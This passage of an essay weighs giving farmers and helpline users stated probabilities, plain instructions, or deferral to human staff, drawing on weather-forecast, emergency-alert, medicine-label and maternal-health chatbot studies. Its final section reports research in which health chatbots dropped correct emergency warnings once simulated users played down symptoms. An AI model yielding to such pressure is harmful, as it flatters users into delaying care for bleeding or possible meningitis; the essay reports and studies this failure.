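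Some farmers would still do better by combining the 9% with what they can see. But a short message has no room to explain what went into the number, so the reader can't tell whether the 9% already accounts for the dry June. The second condition therefore matters more by text than in a conversation with a forecaster.

It also sets a harder test for new forecasts. Beating the 9% shows very little about a weather model, because farmers would not have believed that figure anyway. Aitken and colleagues require a forecast to beat the updated record, which they call the "evolving-expectations" model. They use it as a stand-in for what farmers believe, though some farmers' expectations will be less accurate than a model based on 124 years of rain-gauge data.

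### Making a chance worth sending

AI weather models failed this test without correction. NeuralGCM, a Google model that combines physics with machine learning, gave overconfident chances of monsoon onset and did worse than the updated record. Aitken and colleagues corrected its chances against past outcomes, but it still did worse than the updated record on some measures when forecasting several weeks ahead.

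Part of the difficulty is that farmers need to know whether the rain will last. A few wet days followed by a long dry spell can kill seedlings, so the team counts the monsoon as started only if a five-day wet spell is not followed by a ten-day dry spell within the next month. To forecast a start 15 days away, a model has to predict rain 45 days ahead, which current AI models can't do with any skill.

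Their solution was a statistical model that combines the updated record with rainfall forecasts from NeuralGCM and from AIFS, an AI model from ECMWF. It uses past seasons to set how much weight each source gets at each forecast range. A wet spell in the AI forecast counts for more when lasting rains usually begin, and for less when early showers tend to die out. The model gives a chance of onset for each of the next four weeks, and a chance that onset will come later. Fitting these chances to what actually happened also removes the overconfidence.

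They tested the blend on 2000–2024, predicting each year with a model fitted to the others. Its chances were well calibrated. Its Brier score was about 15% better than the updated record's one week ahead, and still better, but by less, four weeks ahead. In 2025 the monsoon reached mainland India eight days early and then stalled for more than two weeks. That year the blend scored about 20% better than the plain historical record, which did badly because the season was so unusual.

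These gains may be a little smaller in practice, because the AI models had trained on weather data from many of the test years. In tests on 1965–1978, which was outside their training data, the blend was still well calibrated, but its lead was smaller and held only for forecasts up to three weeks ahead. Each forecast also covers a square more than 200 kilometres on a side. A chance that is calibrated for the whole square may not be calibrated for every village in it, so a farmer on its dry edge may have good reason to adjust the number.

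### Students in charge of the salt

The theorem shows what people could do if they were told the chance of an event, and *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012) tested what they actually do. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) describes the experiments in detail.

In the first study, 304 students at the University of Washington each ran an imaginary road company for 120 winter nights. Every night they could pay $1,000 to salt the roads, or not salt and face a $6,000 penalty if it froze. The action threshold was therefore a 17% chance of freezing (1,000 ÷ 6,000). Students could earn about $5 to $10 in real money by playing well.

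Everyone saw a forecast temperature, and one group saw nothing else. Two groups also saw the chance of freezing, either as a percentage ("a 20% chance") or as a count ("20 out of 100 days like this"). A fourth group also got a computer's instruction on whether to salt, based on the 17% threshold.

| What the students saw | Average shortfall per night from the best possible decision |
|---|---|
| Temperature only | $330 |
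| Temperature and instruction | $293 |
| Temperature and percentage | $223 |
| Temperature and count | $205 |

The two groups told the chance salted more often than the other two when salting was worth the money (77% of the time against 70%) and less often when it wasn't (16% against 26%). Both did clearly better than the group given only the temperature, but the group given the instruction did not. Only the group given the chance as a count did significantly better than the instruction group.

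The test favored the instruction, because all the students faced the same costs, so it was right for all of them and obeying it would have given the best average result. Telling people the chance still worked at least as well, even though its main theoretical advantage, that it lets people with different costs make different decisions, did not apply. The instruction failed because students stopped following it, on average after three nights.

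Showing the chance had a significant benefit only among students who saw the more accurate forecasts first. Among those who started with poor forecasts, the format made no significant difference. When the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, where salting is only just worth its cost, students who knew the chance salted less often than the others. Of 155 students who saw a chance, only two described weighing the cost against the penalty. Those who reported a cut-off put it at 27% to 31% on average, well above 17%. People seem to use a stated chance sensibly without calculating a threshold from it, which may leave them exposed to the dangers that matter most, those that are unlikely but ruinous.

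In a third experiment, students given both the chance and the instruction did better than students given only the temperature. LeClerc concludes that the combination works best. But no group saw only the chance, so the experiment can't show how much the instruction added.

The participants were also young people at a university who made the same decision 120 times and saw the result each time. A farmer who sows once or twice a year would need at least 60 years to see 120 outcomes.

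### Who bears the loss

Another argument for telling people the chance is that farmers bear the loss when a sowing fails, so they should decide whether to risk it. This would hold even if instructions produced slightly better harvests. Aitken and colleagues write that they want forecasts to "empower farmers to reach their own decisions". Every instruction depends on a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, and a farmer who is told only to "wait" can't see that judgement. The sender may also have different aims from the farmer. A ministry might reasonably want the largest total harvest, while a family that eats what it grows wants above all to avoid the worst year.

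A water forecast in Washington state shows how people can react when they learn too late that they were taking a risk. The National Research Council's *Making Climate Forecasts Matter* (1999) describes how, in February 1977, a federal agency forecast a severe water shortage in the Yakima valley and told farmers with junior water rights to expect 6% of their normal allocation. Some drilled wells at $25,000 to $250,000 each, and others left land unplanted. By the end of the summer, those farmers had received 70%. They sued for more than $20 million, but the case never went to trial.

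The agency had communicated the uncertainty badly, but it had also made errors in the calculation, so a chance based on that calculation would have been wrong too. Still, a farmer who knew there was a real possibility of getting enough water might have thought longer before hiring a drilling crew.

The argument from autonomy is weaker for people with few choices. The same book reports that many small farmers in northeast Brazil had little flexibility to respond to seasonal forecasts. If someone has one kind of seed and no savings, telling her about a 30% chance of failure can worry her without giving her any choice to make. A sender may also state the odds mainly to avoid blame, leaving a hard decision to the person least equipped to make it.

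An AI helpline raises a further difficulty for Aitken and colleagues' version of the argument, because they assume a sender who can only broadcast forecasts, not advise individuals. An assistant on the phone can ask about irrigation, spare seed and other income, and then fit its instruction to the caller. This would take several questions, and many callers won't know to the nearest thousand rupees what a failed crop would cost them, but two or three good questions would be enough to tell A from B.

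### Rain has a track record and a chatbot's answer usually doesn't

The argument so far assumes that the stated chance is accurate. Suppose farmer A hears that the chance of seed failure is 10% when it is really 40%. She plants, at an average cost of 4,000 rupees. Without a forecast, she would have waited and paid 2,000.

Forecasters can guard against this by checking their past forecasts against rain gauge readings. However, *On the reliability of seasonal climate forecasts* sorts ECMWF's seasonal forecasts into five grades of reliability and finds examples of all five, depending on the region and what was being forecast. So a service that passes on a chance of rain has to check how reliable that type of forecast has been in that region.

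A helpline that tells a farmer "armyworm 70% likely" usually has no record to check that figure against, because it rarely learns which pest it was, whether or not the farmer sprays. Without the outcomes, nobody can tell whether the 70% is calibrated, or correct it as Aitken and colleagues corrected NeuralGCM. Less is also known about how people respond to uncertainty about a fact, such as which pest is in a field. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of the research, found no systematic study of how admitting such uncertainty changes what people do, and much more work on uncertainty about the future.

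The objection is sound for confidence in the answer, but it doesn't apply to the chance of the event. A helpline can pass on a forecaster's tested 60% chance of rain without letting the language model invent a percentage for how confident it is in its answer about a pest.

A diagnosis can also often leave out the number. If spraying for the wrong pest wastes 1,000 rupees, a 30% chance of error costs the farmer 300 rupees on average, and even a 5% chance costs 50. Looking at the plant takes a minute and is worth it at almost any level of doubt, so "check leaf funnel" is useful advice for nearly every farmer, whatever her action threshold.

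Knowing how likely an answer is to be right matters more when the person asking can't check it. A mother may call at night to ask whether her child's fever is malaria, when the nearest test is a day's walk away. A calibrated estimate of the chance could help her decide whether to set out before morning, but the helpline can give her one only if someone has followed up many earlier callers and recorded their test results.

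## The case for telling people what to do

A mother who phones at night about her child's fever has to decide whether to set out before morning. A nurse on the line would probably weigh the odds privately and say "go now" or "give him water and come at eight", rather than give her a percentage.

Many warning services estimate how likely something is, then send an instruction ("wait"), a category ("high risk") or a colour ("amber") instead of the probability. This is close to standard advice among people who study emergency warnings. *Designing Effective Tsunami Messages* (Sutton, Vos and colleagues, 2018) repeats a recommendation from earlier research that warnings should sound certain even when the impact is uncertain.

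A 70-character message has little room for both the chance of rain and a reminder to wear gloves, and the sender may reasonably think the gloves matter more. Someone holding a sick child, or watching water come up the lane, is also badly placed to weigh a 30% risk against the price of a bus fare, and many callers left school before learning percentages. The sender has the forecast, a computer and time, and can compare the chance with the threshold for acting once, for everyone.

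### A weekly call to rice farmers

The largest test of this kind of advice took place in Odisha, a state on India's east coast. The nonprofit Precision Development and the state government built Ama Krushi, a free voice service that calls farmers every week with a recorded message about what to do in their fields. In *The impact of digital agricultural extension service*, Cole, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) recruited 13,675 rice farmers and invited a random half to register.

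The service dealt with uncertain rain mostly by waiting until enough had fallen before advising farmers to sow. When the monsoon was late, it told them to hold off. Advice sent that late leaves out less uncertainty, but it also gives farmers less time to prepare.

Cole and colleagues surveyed the first 5,204 farmers over two seasons. Those with access to the service harvested 4.1% more rice. In the second year, 21% of the farmers without it lost more than half their crop, and the service cut that share by about a tenth, or two farmers in every hundred. Severe losses fell by 21% where rain was scarce, but the service made no difference where a river suddenly flooded the fields, because it had no advance notice and probably no useful instruction to give.

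Farmers reported these results themselves. Satellite estimates showed a yield gain in the first year but not the second, possibly because the researchers had measured the plots only once, at the start. The effect on profits is even less certain. The Innovation Commission's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025) puts the average gain at $4.50 to $13 a farmer, but the trial's first-year survey was consistent with anything from a loss of 1,493 rupees to a gain of 2,146.

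Even so, the service achieved this while farmers heard less than a third of its content. In the first season they answered 55% of the calls and, when they answered, listened to about half of the recording.

For the choice between instructions and chances, the trial has a large gap. The comparison farmers got no calls at all, so it shows that advice beats silence and can't show that advice beats a stated chance. (A trial in Karnataka did send forecasts both with and without advice.)

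### Ninety characters and the end of the world

American researchers have tested for more than a decade how short an instruction can be and still work. They study Wireless Emergency Alerts, which are texts that authorities send to phones near a fire, flood or gunman. The alerts were limited to 90 characters until 2019, and the limit is now 360.

Olson's *A Decade of Wireless Emergency Alerts* covers 6,080 real alerts sent between 2012 and April 2022. Only 64% of the 90-character alerts told people what to do, compared with 88% of the longer ones. Researchers in this field want every warning to include five things: who sent it, what the danger is, where, when, and what to do. Only 2.9% of the short alerts and 21.1% of the long ones included all five.

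In *Comprehensive Testing of Imminent Threat Public Messages for Mobile Devices*, Bean, Liu and colleagues (2014) tested how well people understood what to do after reading a mock alert that was either complete or missing one element. Of those who read the complete alert, 52% scored above the median, compared with 17% of those whose alert had no instruction. People who got no instruction were also more inclined to look for confirmation before acting.

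That is good evidence for including an instruction, but not for leaving out everything else. When the researchers left out the description of the danger, the share of people who scored above the median on understanding the risk fell from 55% to 33%. People seem to want a reason along with the instruction, and a message that says only "Spray" doesn't give a farmer one.

Length mattered more than wording. In a separate comparison, 33% of people given a standard 90-character alert scored above the median on a combined measure of understanding, belief and readiness to decide. Rewriting the alert within 90 characters raised that to 44%, and a 140-character version did no better. With a 1,380-character version, the figure was 80%. Researchers later looked for a middle length. START's *Study shows longer emergency text alerts improve safety* reports that 280-character alerts did better than both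 90- and 140-character ones, while some focus group members found the 1,380-character version too long.

Shortening an instruction can also change its meaning. One 140-character alert in the 2014 tests omitted the word "take" from "take shelter", leaving "Denver PD Shelter now". Some readers thought they should find a shelter run by the Denver police.

A service limited to short messages can send several. In the tsunami experiment, 401 adults imagined a holiday on the Californian coast and read one of four warnings. A single 140-character text scored 4.27 out of 6 for understanding. A longer rewritten warning scored 4.95, and the same words split into eleven texts scored 4.82. The difference between those two scores was not statistically significant. Eleven texts would be expensive for a farm helpline that pays by the message, but three might be affordable.

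Repetition may help too. Baruch and Still (2025), in *Cognitive Load and Memory for Wireless Emergency Alerts*, interrupted students playing a card game with a 360-character tornado alert, shown for 15 seconds. After one showing, 9% could answer a question about how to protect themselves, and after three showings 36% could. The analysis included only 35 students, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but a caller who hears advice once while minding children is distracted in much the same way as the students who saw the alert once.

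The most recent experiments favour a fixed format. Sutton, Olson and colleagues (2025), in *The Complete Message is the Best Message*, compared alerts like those New York City already sends with alerts built from a standard list of phrases. People understood and believed the standardised alerts more, and were more confident that they could protect themselves. Sutton (2025), in *Tools for Effective Alerts and Warnings Issued as Wireless Emergency Alerts*, adds that the format made no difference to how well people could decide what to do, although alerts are meant to help with that decision. A repeat with 1,676 people in five other cities again favoured the standard phrases.

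All these experiments share two limits. People reported what they would do about an imaginary danger, and the experiments compared one instruction with a better one, never an instruction with a stated probability. They do show that an instruction needs other information with it to be effective. In a 70-character message, a sender who leaves out the probability to make room for advice may still not have enough room for advice that works.

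### Pills in the morning

Medicine labels make a cleaner comparison, because two versions of a label can contain the same facts. With "Take two tablets twice daily," the patient has to do some simple arithmetic and choose when to take the tablets. "Take two tablets in the morning and two in the evening" removes both steps.

Terry Davis, Michael Wolf and colleagues found in 2006 that, among American clinic patients with low literacy, 71% could correctly state the instruction to take two tablets twice daily, but only 35% could show how many pills that meant in a day. About half of those who seemed to understand the label would have got the dose wrong.

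In 2009 the same group tested different label wordings on 359 patients. Patients correctly understood labels that named a part of the day, such as "morning", 89% of the time. The figure was 77% for exact clock times, 61% for "twice a day", and 53% for intervals in hours.

The improvement was smaller in real use. In a trial that Wolf and colleagues published in 2016, 845 patients with diabetes or high blood pressure received either ordinary labels or redesigned ones with explicit times. After nine months, 86% of those with the new labels were using their medicines properly, compared with 77% of those with ordinary labels. The new labels did not make patients overall more likely to keep taking their medicines, though they did help those with limited literacy.

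This is the best support for the claim that senders should do the arithmetic. But a ministry that turns a 30% chance into "wait" discards information, while a pharmacist who rewrites a dose does not, because the dose is certain and the same for every patient with that prescription.

### A colour for the weather

Weather services have moved closer to giving instructions by warning people about the effects of the weather. An impact-based warning replaces "gusts of 110 km/h" with "falling trees may block roads and cut power". Britain's Met Office grades its warnings yellow, amber or red based on both how bad the effects would be and how likely they are.

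The colour saves space, but it is ambiguous. A yellow warning can mean that minor disruption is likely, or that severe disruption is possible but unlikely. Someone with a flight to catch cares about the first and someone living in a caravan under a tree cares about the second, but they can't tell from the word "yellow" which one is forecast. The Met Office publishes the grid it uses to choose the colour, but a person who gets the warning in a text is unlikely to see it.

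Describing consequences may also do less than its supporters hope. Someone told that trees will fall must still work out that she should move her car. Sally Potter and colleagues tested warnings about impacts in New Zealand in 2018, using an imaginary windstorm and 1,364 people. The warnings made the storm seem more threatening but hardly changed what people intended to do.

### Turning a caveat into an instruction

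Safety caveats are usually descriptions rather than instructions. The 44-character message "This advice is not suitable for severe cases" helps only readers who can recognise a severe case. "If the child cannot drink, go to the clinic today" is five characters longer, but to use it the reader only needs to have offered the child some water.

To tell people what to do, a writer has to pick a sign they can see for themselves, attach one action to it and say when to act. Sutton's standard phrases for hurricanes include several of this type, such as "IF IN A LOW-LYING AREA, move to higher ground". The form suits a short message because people can skip the rest if the condition doesn't apply to them.

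A specific instruction can also fail. The new message names only one danger sign, whereas the vague caveat covered every severe case, so a mother whose child drinks well but has had a convulsion may take the text as permission to stay home. Adding the second sign helps, and "If the child cannot drink or has a fit, go to the clinic today" still fits in 70 Latin characters, but there are more danger signs than these two, and somebody has to choose which to include. The action can be vague too. After a flood in Boulder, Colorado, Bean, Liu and their co-workers found that residents disagreed widely about what "proceed to higher ground" meant.

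Here is the armyworm message again, rewritten this way in 159 characters:

> Open leaf funnel. If you see caterpillars, spray it on a dry morning in gloves and mask, then don't harvest for 14 days. If you see none, don't spray. Call us.

This version states neither the 70% nor the 60%, but for this farmer it is probably better than the one that turned both into "likely". She can now look in the funnel to check for the pest, and she keeps her money if the funnel is empty. The fourteen days are now counted from the day she sprays. However, the message no longer names the pest, which is a loss if she has to ask a shopkeeper for the right product.

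At 70 characters the rewrite is tighter:

> If caterpillars in funnel: spray, gloves, mask. No harvest for 14 days

Including the condition left no room to mention the dry morning, so she may well spray in the afternoon rain and waste a bottle of pesticide. Spraying for the wrong pest would also waste a bottle, and looking first costs nothing, but some editors might cut the condition instead.

### Two farmers, one instruction

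The armyworm message works for nearly everyone because looking in the funnel takes little effort. It is harder to give everyone the same advice about sowing, because some farmers have more to lose than others. If seed sown now has a 30% chance of failing, a farmer who would lose 10,000 rupees should wait, but one with spare seed should plant.

Suppose the ministry's list has equal numbers of each. The table shows how much each message costs farmers on average, in rupees, compared with the best choice each farmer could have made.

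| Message and response | Farmer A | Farmer B | Average per farmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait", and everyone obeys | 0 | 800 | 400 |
| "Plant", and everyone obeys | 1,000 | 0 | 500 |
| "30% chance of failing", and everyone chooses well | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "30% chance of failing", and everyone chooses wrongly | 1,000 | 800 | 900 |

"Wait" is the better instruction, at 400 rupees a head. The stated chance costs 900 rupees times the share of farmers who misread it and choose wrongly. The instruction therefore wins only if

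900 × share > 400, or share > **44%**

That figure is hard to reach, and harder than it looks, because people who misread a number don't always choose wrongly. If they choose at random, half of them get it right, and 89% of recipients would have to misread the message before "wait" did better. If they ignore the number and do what they usually do, A waits and B plants, and nobody loses anything.

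An instruction also works worst at the 30% forecast, because 30% falls between the two farmers' thresholds. At a 10% chance of failure both should plant, and at 60% both should wait, so a single instruction suits both. A wrong choice costs an average of 1,300 rupees at 10% and 2,200 rupees at 60%. If all three forecasts are equally common, the instruction costs 400 rupees over three such seasons, compared with 4,400 rupees if everyone chooses wrongly. The break-even share drops from 44% to about 9%, or 18% for people who choose by coin toss. People probably make fewer mistakes when the number is far from their own threshold, but a ministry that sends the same kind of message every year should give more weight to the three-season figure than to the 44%.

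Both figures depend on the assumptions that the forecast is calibrated, that A and B make the wrong choice equally often, and that a rupee matters equally to both. They also depend on everyone obeying, but Joslyn and LeClerc's students obeyed for only three nights on average.

Random disobedience does little damage. When half of all farmers ignore "wait" and plant, the average cost rises only from 400 rupees to 450, because each B who disobeys saves almost as much as each A loses. Which farmers disobey matters far more. If only the Bs ignore the message, because they know they have spare seed, the cost falls to zero. If only the As ignore it, because they are short of money and can't bear to lose part of the season, the cost rises to 900 rupees.

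### Whose threshold, and whose fault

The choice of instruction also involves a value judgement, even though the message looks like plain advice. "Wait" had a lower average loss than "plant" because the two groups were the same size. Once Bs make up more than 56% of the list, "plant" has the lower average loss, and a ministry that minimises average losses will send it to the As as well. This costs the As an average of 1,000 rupees each, but three in ten of these households, which have no spare seed, lose 10,000.

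But officials also have a reason to avoid blame. If the ministry texts "plant" and the seed dies, thousands of people have the text on their phones. If it texts "wait" and the rains hold, farmers lose part of the season, but that loss is harder to see and harder to blame on anyone. An official who wants to avoid blame will therefore lean towards "wait", even when the chance of failure is 10% and waiting leaves the average farmer 1,300 rupees worse off.

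Defenders of instructions can reasonably answer the objection that people's circumstances differ by proposing different instructions for different groups. Ama Krushi already sorts farmers by place, land type and sowing method. It recommends flood-tolerant seed in some areas, but not to farmers on high ground, who have no use for it. One question about spare seed would be enough to separate A from B. Each farmer put in the wrong group would lose an average of 900 rupees, the same as from misreading. If a quarter of farmers were sorted wrongly, the average loss across all farmers would be 225 rupees, which at a 30% chance is still better than telling everyone to wait.

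A service that can't ask questions can let people sort themselves:

> No spare seed? Wait for steady rain. Spare seed? Sow now.

This wording takes 57 characters, 16 more than the stated chance, and leads both farmers to the right choice without a percentage. It is less useful to someone who has irrigation, or half the seed he would need to sow again, because he could work out his own answer from "30%" but not from this. Each added condition also makes the text longer, and by the third or fourth it is harder to follow than the number it replaced.

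A conditional instruction works only if the person can check the condition. A farmer can count her seed and open a leaf funnel. A mother can see whether her child drinks, but she can't see whether the fever is malaria, so "if it is malaria, give these tablets" leaves the hardest part, the diagnosis, to her. If the helpline drops the "if" and tells her to give the tablets, the advice is right only if the helpline's diagnosis is right, and she can't tell that from the instruction.

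## The case for answering only when sure and passing the rest to a person

When a mother calls about her child's fever, a nurse can ask how long it has lasted and whether the child is drinking, then change the advice based on her answers. A text message can't do that, whether it gives the odds or an instruction.

The third policy is based on that difference. Short messages convey doubt poorly, so the service should instead use the assistant's doubt to decide whether it answers and, if not, who does.

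### Setting the cut-off

The assistant drafts an answer to each question, and software scores how likely the draft is to be right. One common method is to have the model answer the same question 20 times and count how many of the answers agree. The service sends any draft that scores above a chosen cut-off, say 80%. For the rest, it passes the question to an adviser or nurse and tells the person that someone will call. This depends on the scores being reasonably good, which we assume for now.

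Suppose a helpline gets 1,000 questions a day. If the AI assistant answers them all, it gets 150 wrong. With a confidence cut-off, it answers 700 and gets 35 wrong, so its error rate drops from 15% to 5%. The 300 drafts it holds back contain the other 115 errors, but also 185 right answers that people now have to wait for.

Suppose the staff are always right but can answer only 100 questions a day. They are 200 questions behind after the first day and 1,000 behind after the fifth, when a newly referred farmer would wait ten days. The table shows a typical day once the backlog has formed, and counts only answers that arrive the same day.

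| Policy | Right | Wrong | No answer that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 850 | 150 | 0 |
| Cut-off, with enough staff | 965 | 35 | 0 |
| Cut-off, 100 a day, oldest questions first | 665 | 35 | 300 |
| Cut-off, 100 a day, today's questions first | 765 | 35 | 200 |
| Lower cut-off, only the 100 least certain referred | 910 | 90 | 0 |

With enough staff, the cut-off is better on every measure. In the third row, the staff work just as hard but spend the whole day on old questions. Compared with answering everything, this prevents 115 wrong answers but loses 185 right ones, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least 1.6 times as much harm as a right one does good (185 ÷ 115). Taking today's questions first lowers that ratio to 0.74, but the service then has to tell 200 people a day that nobody will call.

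The last row assumes that the 100 least certain drafts contain 60 of the errors. The assistant answers the other 200 held-back questions, getting 145 right and 55 wrong. This beats answering everything, and it also beats the stricter cut-off unless a wrong answer does more than 2.6 times as much harm as a right one does good (145 ÷ 55). I would expect wrong answers to do that much harm when the question is about drug doses, but not for most questions about weeding.

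*Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) treats abstention as a special case of referral, with one expert and a constant cost. On a busy helpline the cost isn't constant, because every referral makes the people behind it wait longer. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, worked out the best rule for that situation. The assistant should refer a question when

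chance of being wrong × cost of a wrong answer > cost of the expert's time + cost of the extra waiting

Their simulations assigned a penalty of 1 to a wrong answer and 0.25 to an expert's review. If a referral delayed nobody, the assistant should refer any question it had more than a 25% chance of getting wrong. If the delay added 0.20 to the penalty for a referral, that threshold would rise to 45%. The assistant should therefore send some answers when the queue is long that it would have held back when the queue was shorter. This is uncomfortable on a health line, where two women could ask the same question and only one get an expert's review, because the other texted at a busy time.

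Better sorting may also shorten the queue. DIHI, a health innovation institute at Duke University in the United States, reports that with automated sorting, the average reply time for patients' messages dropped from about three days to one. The formal evaluation began only in February 2026.

### Nurses behind a text line

Health lines often sort messages by how dangerous the problem is, as well as by how unsure the assistant is. Even if an assistant is certain that heavy bleeding late in pregnancy needs a hospital, the message should still go to a nurse, who can ask whether the woman has transport. The rule above allows for this, since a small chance of error matters a great deal when the error could kill someone.

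PROMPTS, the Kenyan text service for mothers, labels each incoming message by subject and priority. In *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women*, Vatsa, Chang and colleagues (2025) report that the service replied automatically in about 86% of cases. The rest went to trained staff, who worked around the clock and answered high-priority messages within a minute.

By February 2025 the service was receiving about 12,000 questions a day, according to IDRC's *Scaling up health-care access for pregnant women and mothers using artificial intelligence*. If 86% were still answered automatically, about 1,680 a day went to staff. At an assumed five minutes each, those questions would take 140 hours to answer, or 18 people working eight-hour shifts. Answering all 12,000 by hand would take 125 people. Automating replies to easy questions makes it affordable to have a nurse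 answer the hard ones.

It is less clear whether the nurses change what happens to mothers. Jacaranda, the nonprofit that runs PROMPTS, introduced a new sorting model in June 2022. By its own figures, which Penn State published, staff called within an hour when a mother's message was flagged, and 85% of these mothers went to hospital. Some would have gone anyway, and there was no comparison group to show how many.

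The randomised trial by Vatsa and colleagues compared women offered PROMPTS with women who were not. It followed 6,139 women recruited at 40 health facilities and found modest gains in knowledge, preparation for birth and routine care. It found no significant effect on its overall measure of whether women sought care for danger signs, where a nurse on the line ought to matter most. One part of that measure did improve, with 16% of women offered PROMPTS seeking care for their own danger signs after the birth, compared with 14% of the others. But the trial tested the whole service, including reminders and weekly advice, and most of it took place before the new sorting model was introduced.

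One of IDRC's success stories shows how hard it is to decide which messages to pass to a person. Veronica Kavindu, in the last trimester of her second pregnancy, had headaches, swollen legs and abdominal cramps. PROMPTS advised her to drink more water, raise her legs, and visit a health centre if she started bleeding. She was pleased with the service, and a later call from a staff member convinced her that "this is real". But headaches and swelling late in pregnancy can also be signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure, and waiting for bleeding does not protect against it. I would want a cautious system to pass her message to a nurse.

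### How many false alarms can the staff take?

A service can catch more emergencies by referring more messages to a person, but it will then refer more harmless ones too. In *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care*, Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off for an Indian service on WhatsApp. Their system checks each message for danger signs before the language model writes anything, and replies to risky messages with text that experts wrote in advance. On 150 test questions, it caught 78 of 90 emergencies and raised false alarms on 9 of 60 harmless questions. It caught 95.6% of the emergencies that needed help immediately and 77.8% of those that needed care the same day.

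A 15% false-alarm rate would produce far more false alarms per emergency in real use than in the test, because 60% of the test questions were emergencies and most real messages are harmless. Suppose that 10 messages in 1,000 are emergencies. At the same rates, the system would flag about 9 of them along with 149 harmless messages, so a nurse would make about 18 calls for each emergency she found.

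Real questions may be easier to sort than the test set. When Jha and colleagues ran the system on 781 questions from Indian women, it gave the emergency reply to only four, and experts agreed with all four. It refused 13 others as outside its scope. Two of those refusals were mistakes, including one to a woman who vaguely described pain that might have been a crisis. The experts labelled only the 17 questions the system had diverted, so their check can't show how many of the other 764 were emergencies.

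Ending every answer with "see a professional" has the same problem, because it doesn't help a woman decide which symptoms are worth the bus fare. A real referral takes up someone's time, so the service has a reason to limit referrals, but it has little reason to limit stock advice that takes almost no one's time.

### When nobody calls back

ASHABot is a WhatsApp assistant for community health workers in Rajasthan, India. The workers, known as ASHAs, are volunteers with three to four weeks of initial training. If the bot couldn't find an answer in its approved documents, it replied "I don't know" and sent the question to several nurse-midwives, who supervise the ASHAs. It passed on an answer once at least three of them agreed. The nurse-midwives had no time set aside for these referrals.

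In *ASHABot*, Ramjee, Meena and colleagues (2024) followed 20 ASHAs and 15 midwives for 107 days. The bot referred 264 questions to the midwives, who agreed on answers to 19. Those answers took 59 hours on average, and by then the ASHAs had usually found an answer elsewhere. The bot sent the midwives 6,915 requests for help, and they accepted 22%. The ASHAs sent over a third of their messages between 5 and 9 a.m., while the midwives sent no answers after 5 p.m. Midwives told the researchers they worried about the extra work and being held responsible for their answers.

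Answering only when sure had worked well. In a pilot with test users, the bot declined to answer 75 of 374 questions, and reviewers marked only 9 of its 299 answers as inaccurate. But too few people had time to answer the questions it declined. Because the midwives had only 18 months of training, Ramjee and colleagues required three answers per question, which made the shortage worse.

PROMPTS avoids this by having dedicated helpdesk staff, who need funding. Mulago Foundation's *Jacaranda Health* puts the cost of the whole service at about $2.50 per mother, of which Kenyan counties pay 10% and donors the rest. In Ghana, the government has committed to covering costs such as helpdesk staffing.

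A service that passes questions to staff needs enough of them, and needs them on duty when people ask. GiveDirectly's *What 21,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about AI utility in extreme poverty contexts* describes a chatbot that the charity offered to 832 people in rural Rwanda. Use rose late at night, when other services were closed. The bot responds to worrying questions with a link to GiveDirectly's call centre, which helps at night only if the centre is staffed then.

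Refusing to answer and then not calling back may do more harm than giving a doubtful answer. Of the 300 draft answers that the invented helpline held back, 62% were right. A farmer who gets "An adviser will call you" and then hears nothing will probably ask the shop that sells pesticide. If the shop is right half the time, she would have been better off with the draft.

The person who calls back can also be wrong, although the table assumed otherwise. Rutunda, Williams and colleagues collected more than 5,000 questions from Rwandan community health workers for *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, and found that AI tools generally did well in a comparison with local clinicians. A person can still examine the child or phone the clinic, but for a question of fact, referral may lead to a slower answer that is no better.

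### One more question before giving up

Sometimes the system is unsure what was asked, and the person who asked can clear that up faster than an expert can. Most of ASHABot's "I don't know" replies in the pilot came from errors in translation or speech recognition. The software translated "ASHA" as "hope", which is what the word means in Hindi, and transcribed Antara, an injectable contraceptive, as "Anna". Ramjee and colleagues then showed the worker how the software had transcribed her question, so that she could rephrase it. In another case, the software transcribed a newborn's slow breathing as a "slow mother-in-law" (the Hindi words differ by one nasal sound). The bot pointed out the likely mistake and answered the question the worker had meant to ask.

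Missing facts also cause errors. Experts rated 59 of the Indian maternal chatbot's ordinary answers and found serious errors in two, both in reply to vague questions. In one, the chatbot assumed how far along a woman's pregnancy was and reassured her. The same system treats a severe headache with changes in vision as an emergency during pregnancy but as a reason for same-day care after the birth. A 27-character question, "Pregnant now, or baby born?", is enough to find out which applies.

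The same approach improves the armyworm refusal, which told the farmer not to spray and to wait for a call:

> Not sure. Look in leaf funnel. Caterpillars? Reply 1. None? Reply 2.

At 68 characters, this still fits in the smallest text. It takes one message each way, and the farmer may have to pay for hers, but it removes most of the doubt before the assistant gives its advice. If she replies 2 and the leaves are still full of holes, it is now worth waiting for an adviser.

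On a voice line, the equivalent is a short answer followed by "press 2 to hear more". People seem to take up a next step when a service offers one. ASHABot suggested related questions after its answers, and 1,040 of the ASHAs' 1,761 messages were taps on those suggestions, while 251 were typed. But callers to the Zambian voice line asked a follow-up only about a third of the time, so rules about gloves or waiting before harvest belong in the short answer. The longer answer can give the reasons or describe the caterpillar's life cycle.

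Another key can connect the caller to a person. At India's Kisan Call Centres, which advised farmers by phone long before language models, a human adviser answers the call. The adviser can bring in a specialist from a university or a state agriculture department while the farmer is still on the line, so the farmer doesn't have to wait for a return call.

### Talking the assistant out of it

People can also argue during a conversation. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) tested WhatsApp health bots from India, Kenya and South Africa with more than 5,000 turns of simulated conversation. It based the simulated users on the bots' real users, who may play down a symptom because they are frightened, can't afford treatment or don't want to lose a day's work.

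The bots correctly recognised emergencies at first but backed down when the user made light of the symptoms without adding any medical facts. One agreed with a pregnant woman that her vaginal bleeding was "not a problem" because it had followed intercourse. Another agreed that a child with an ear infection, a bad headache and sensitivity to light could wait until morning, although these can be signs of meningitis. Both a model trained for medicine and general models from OpenAI and Anthropic backed down in this way.

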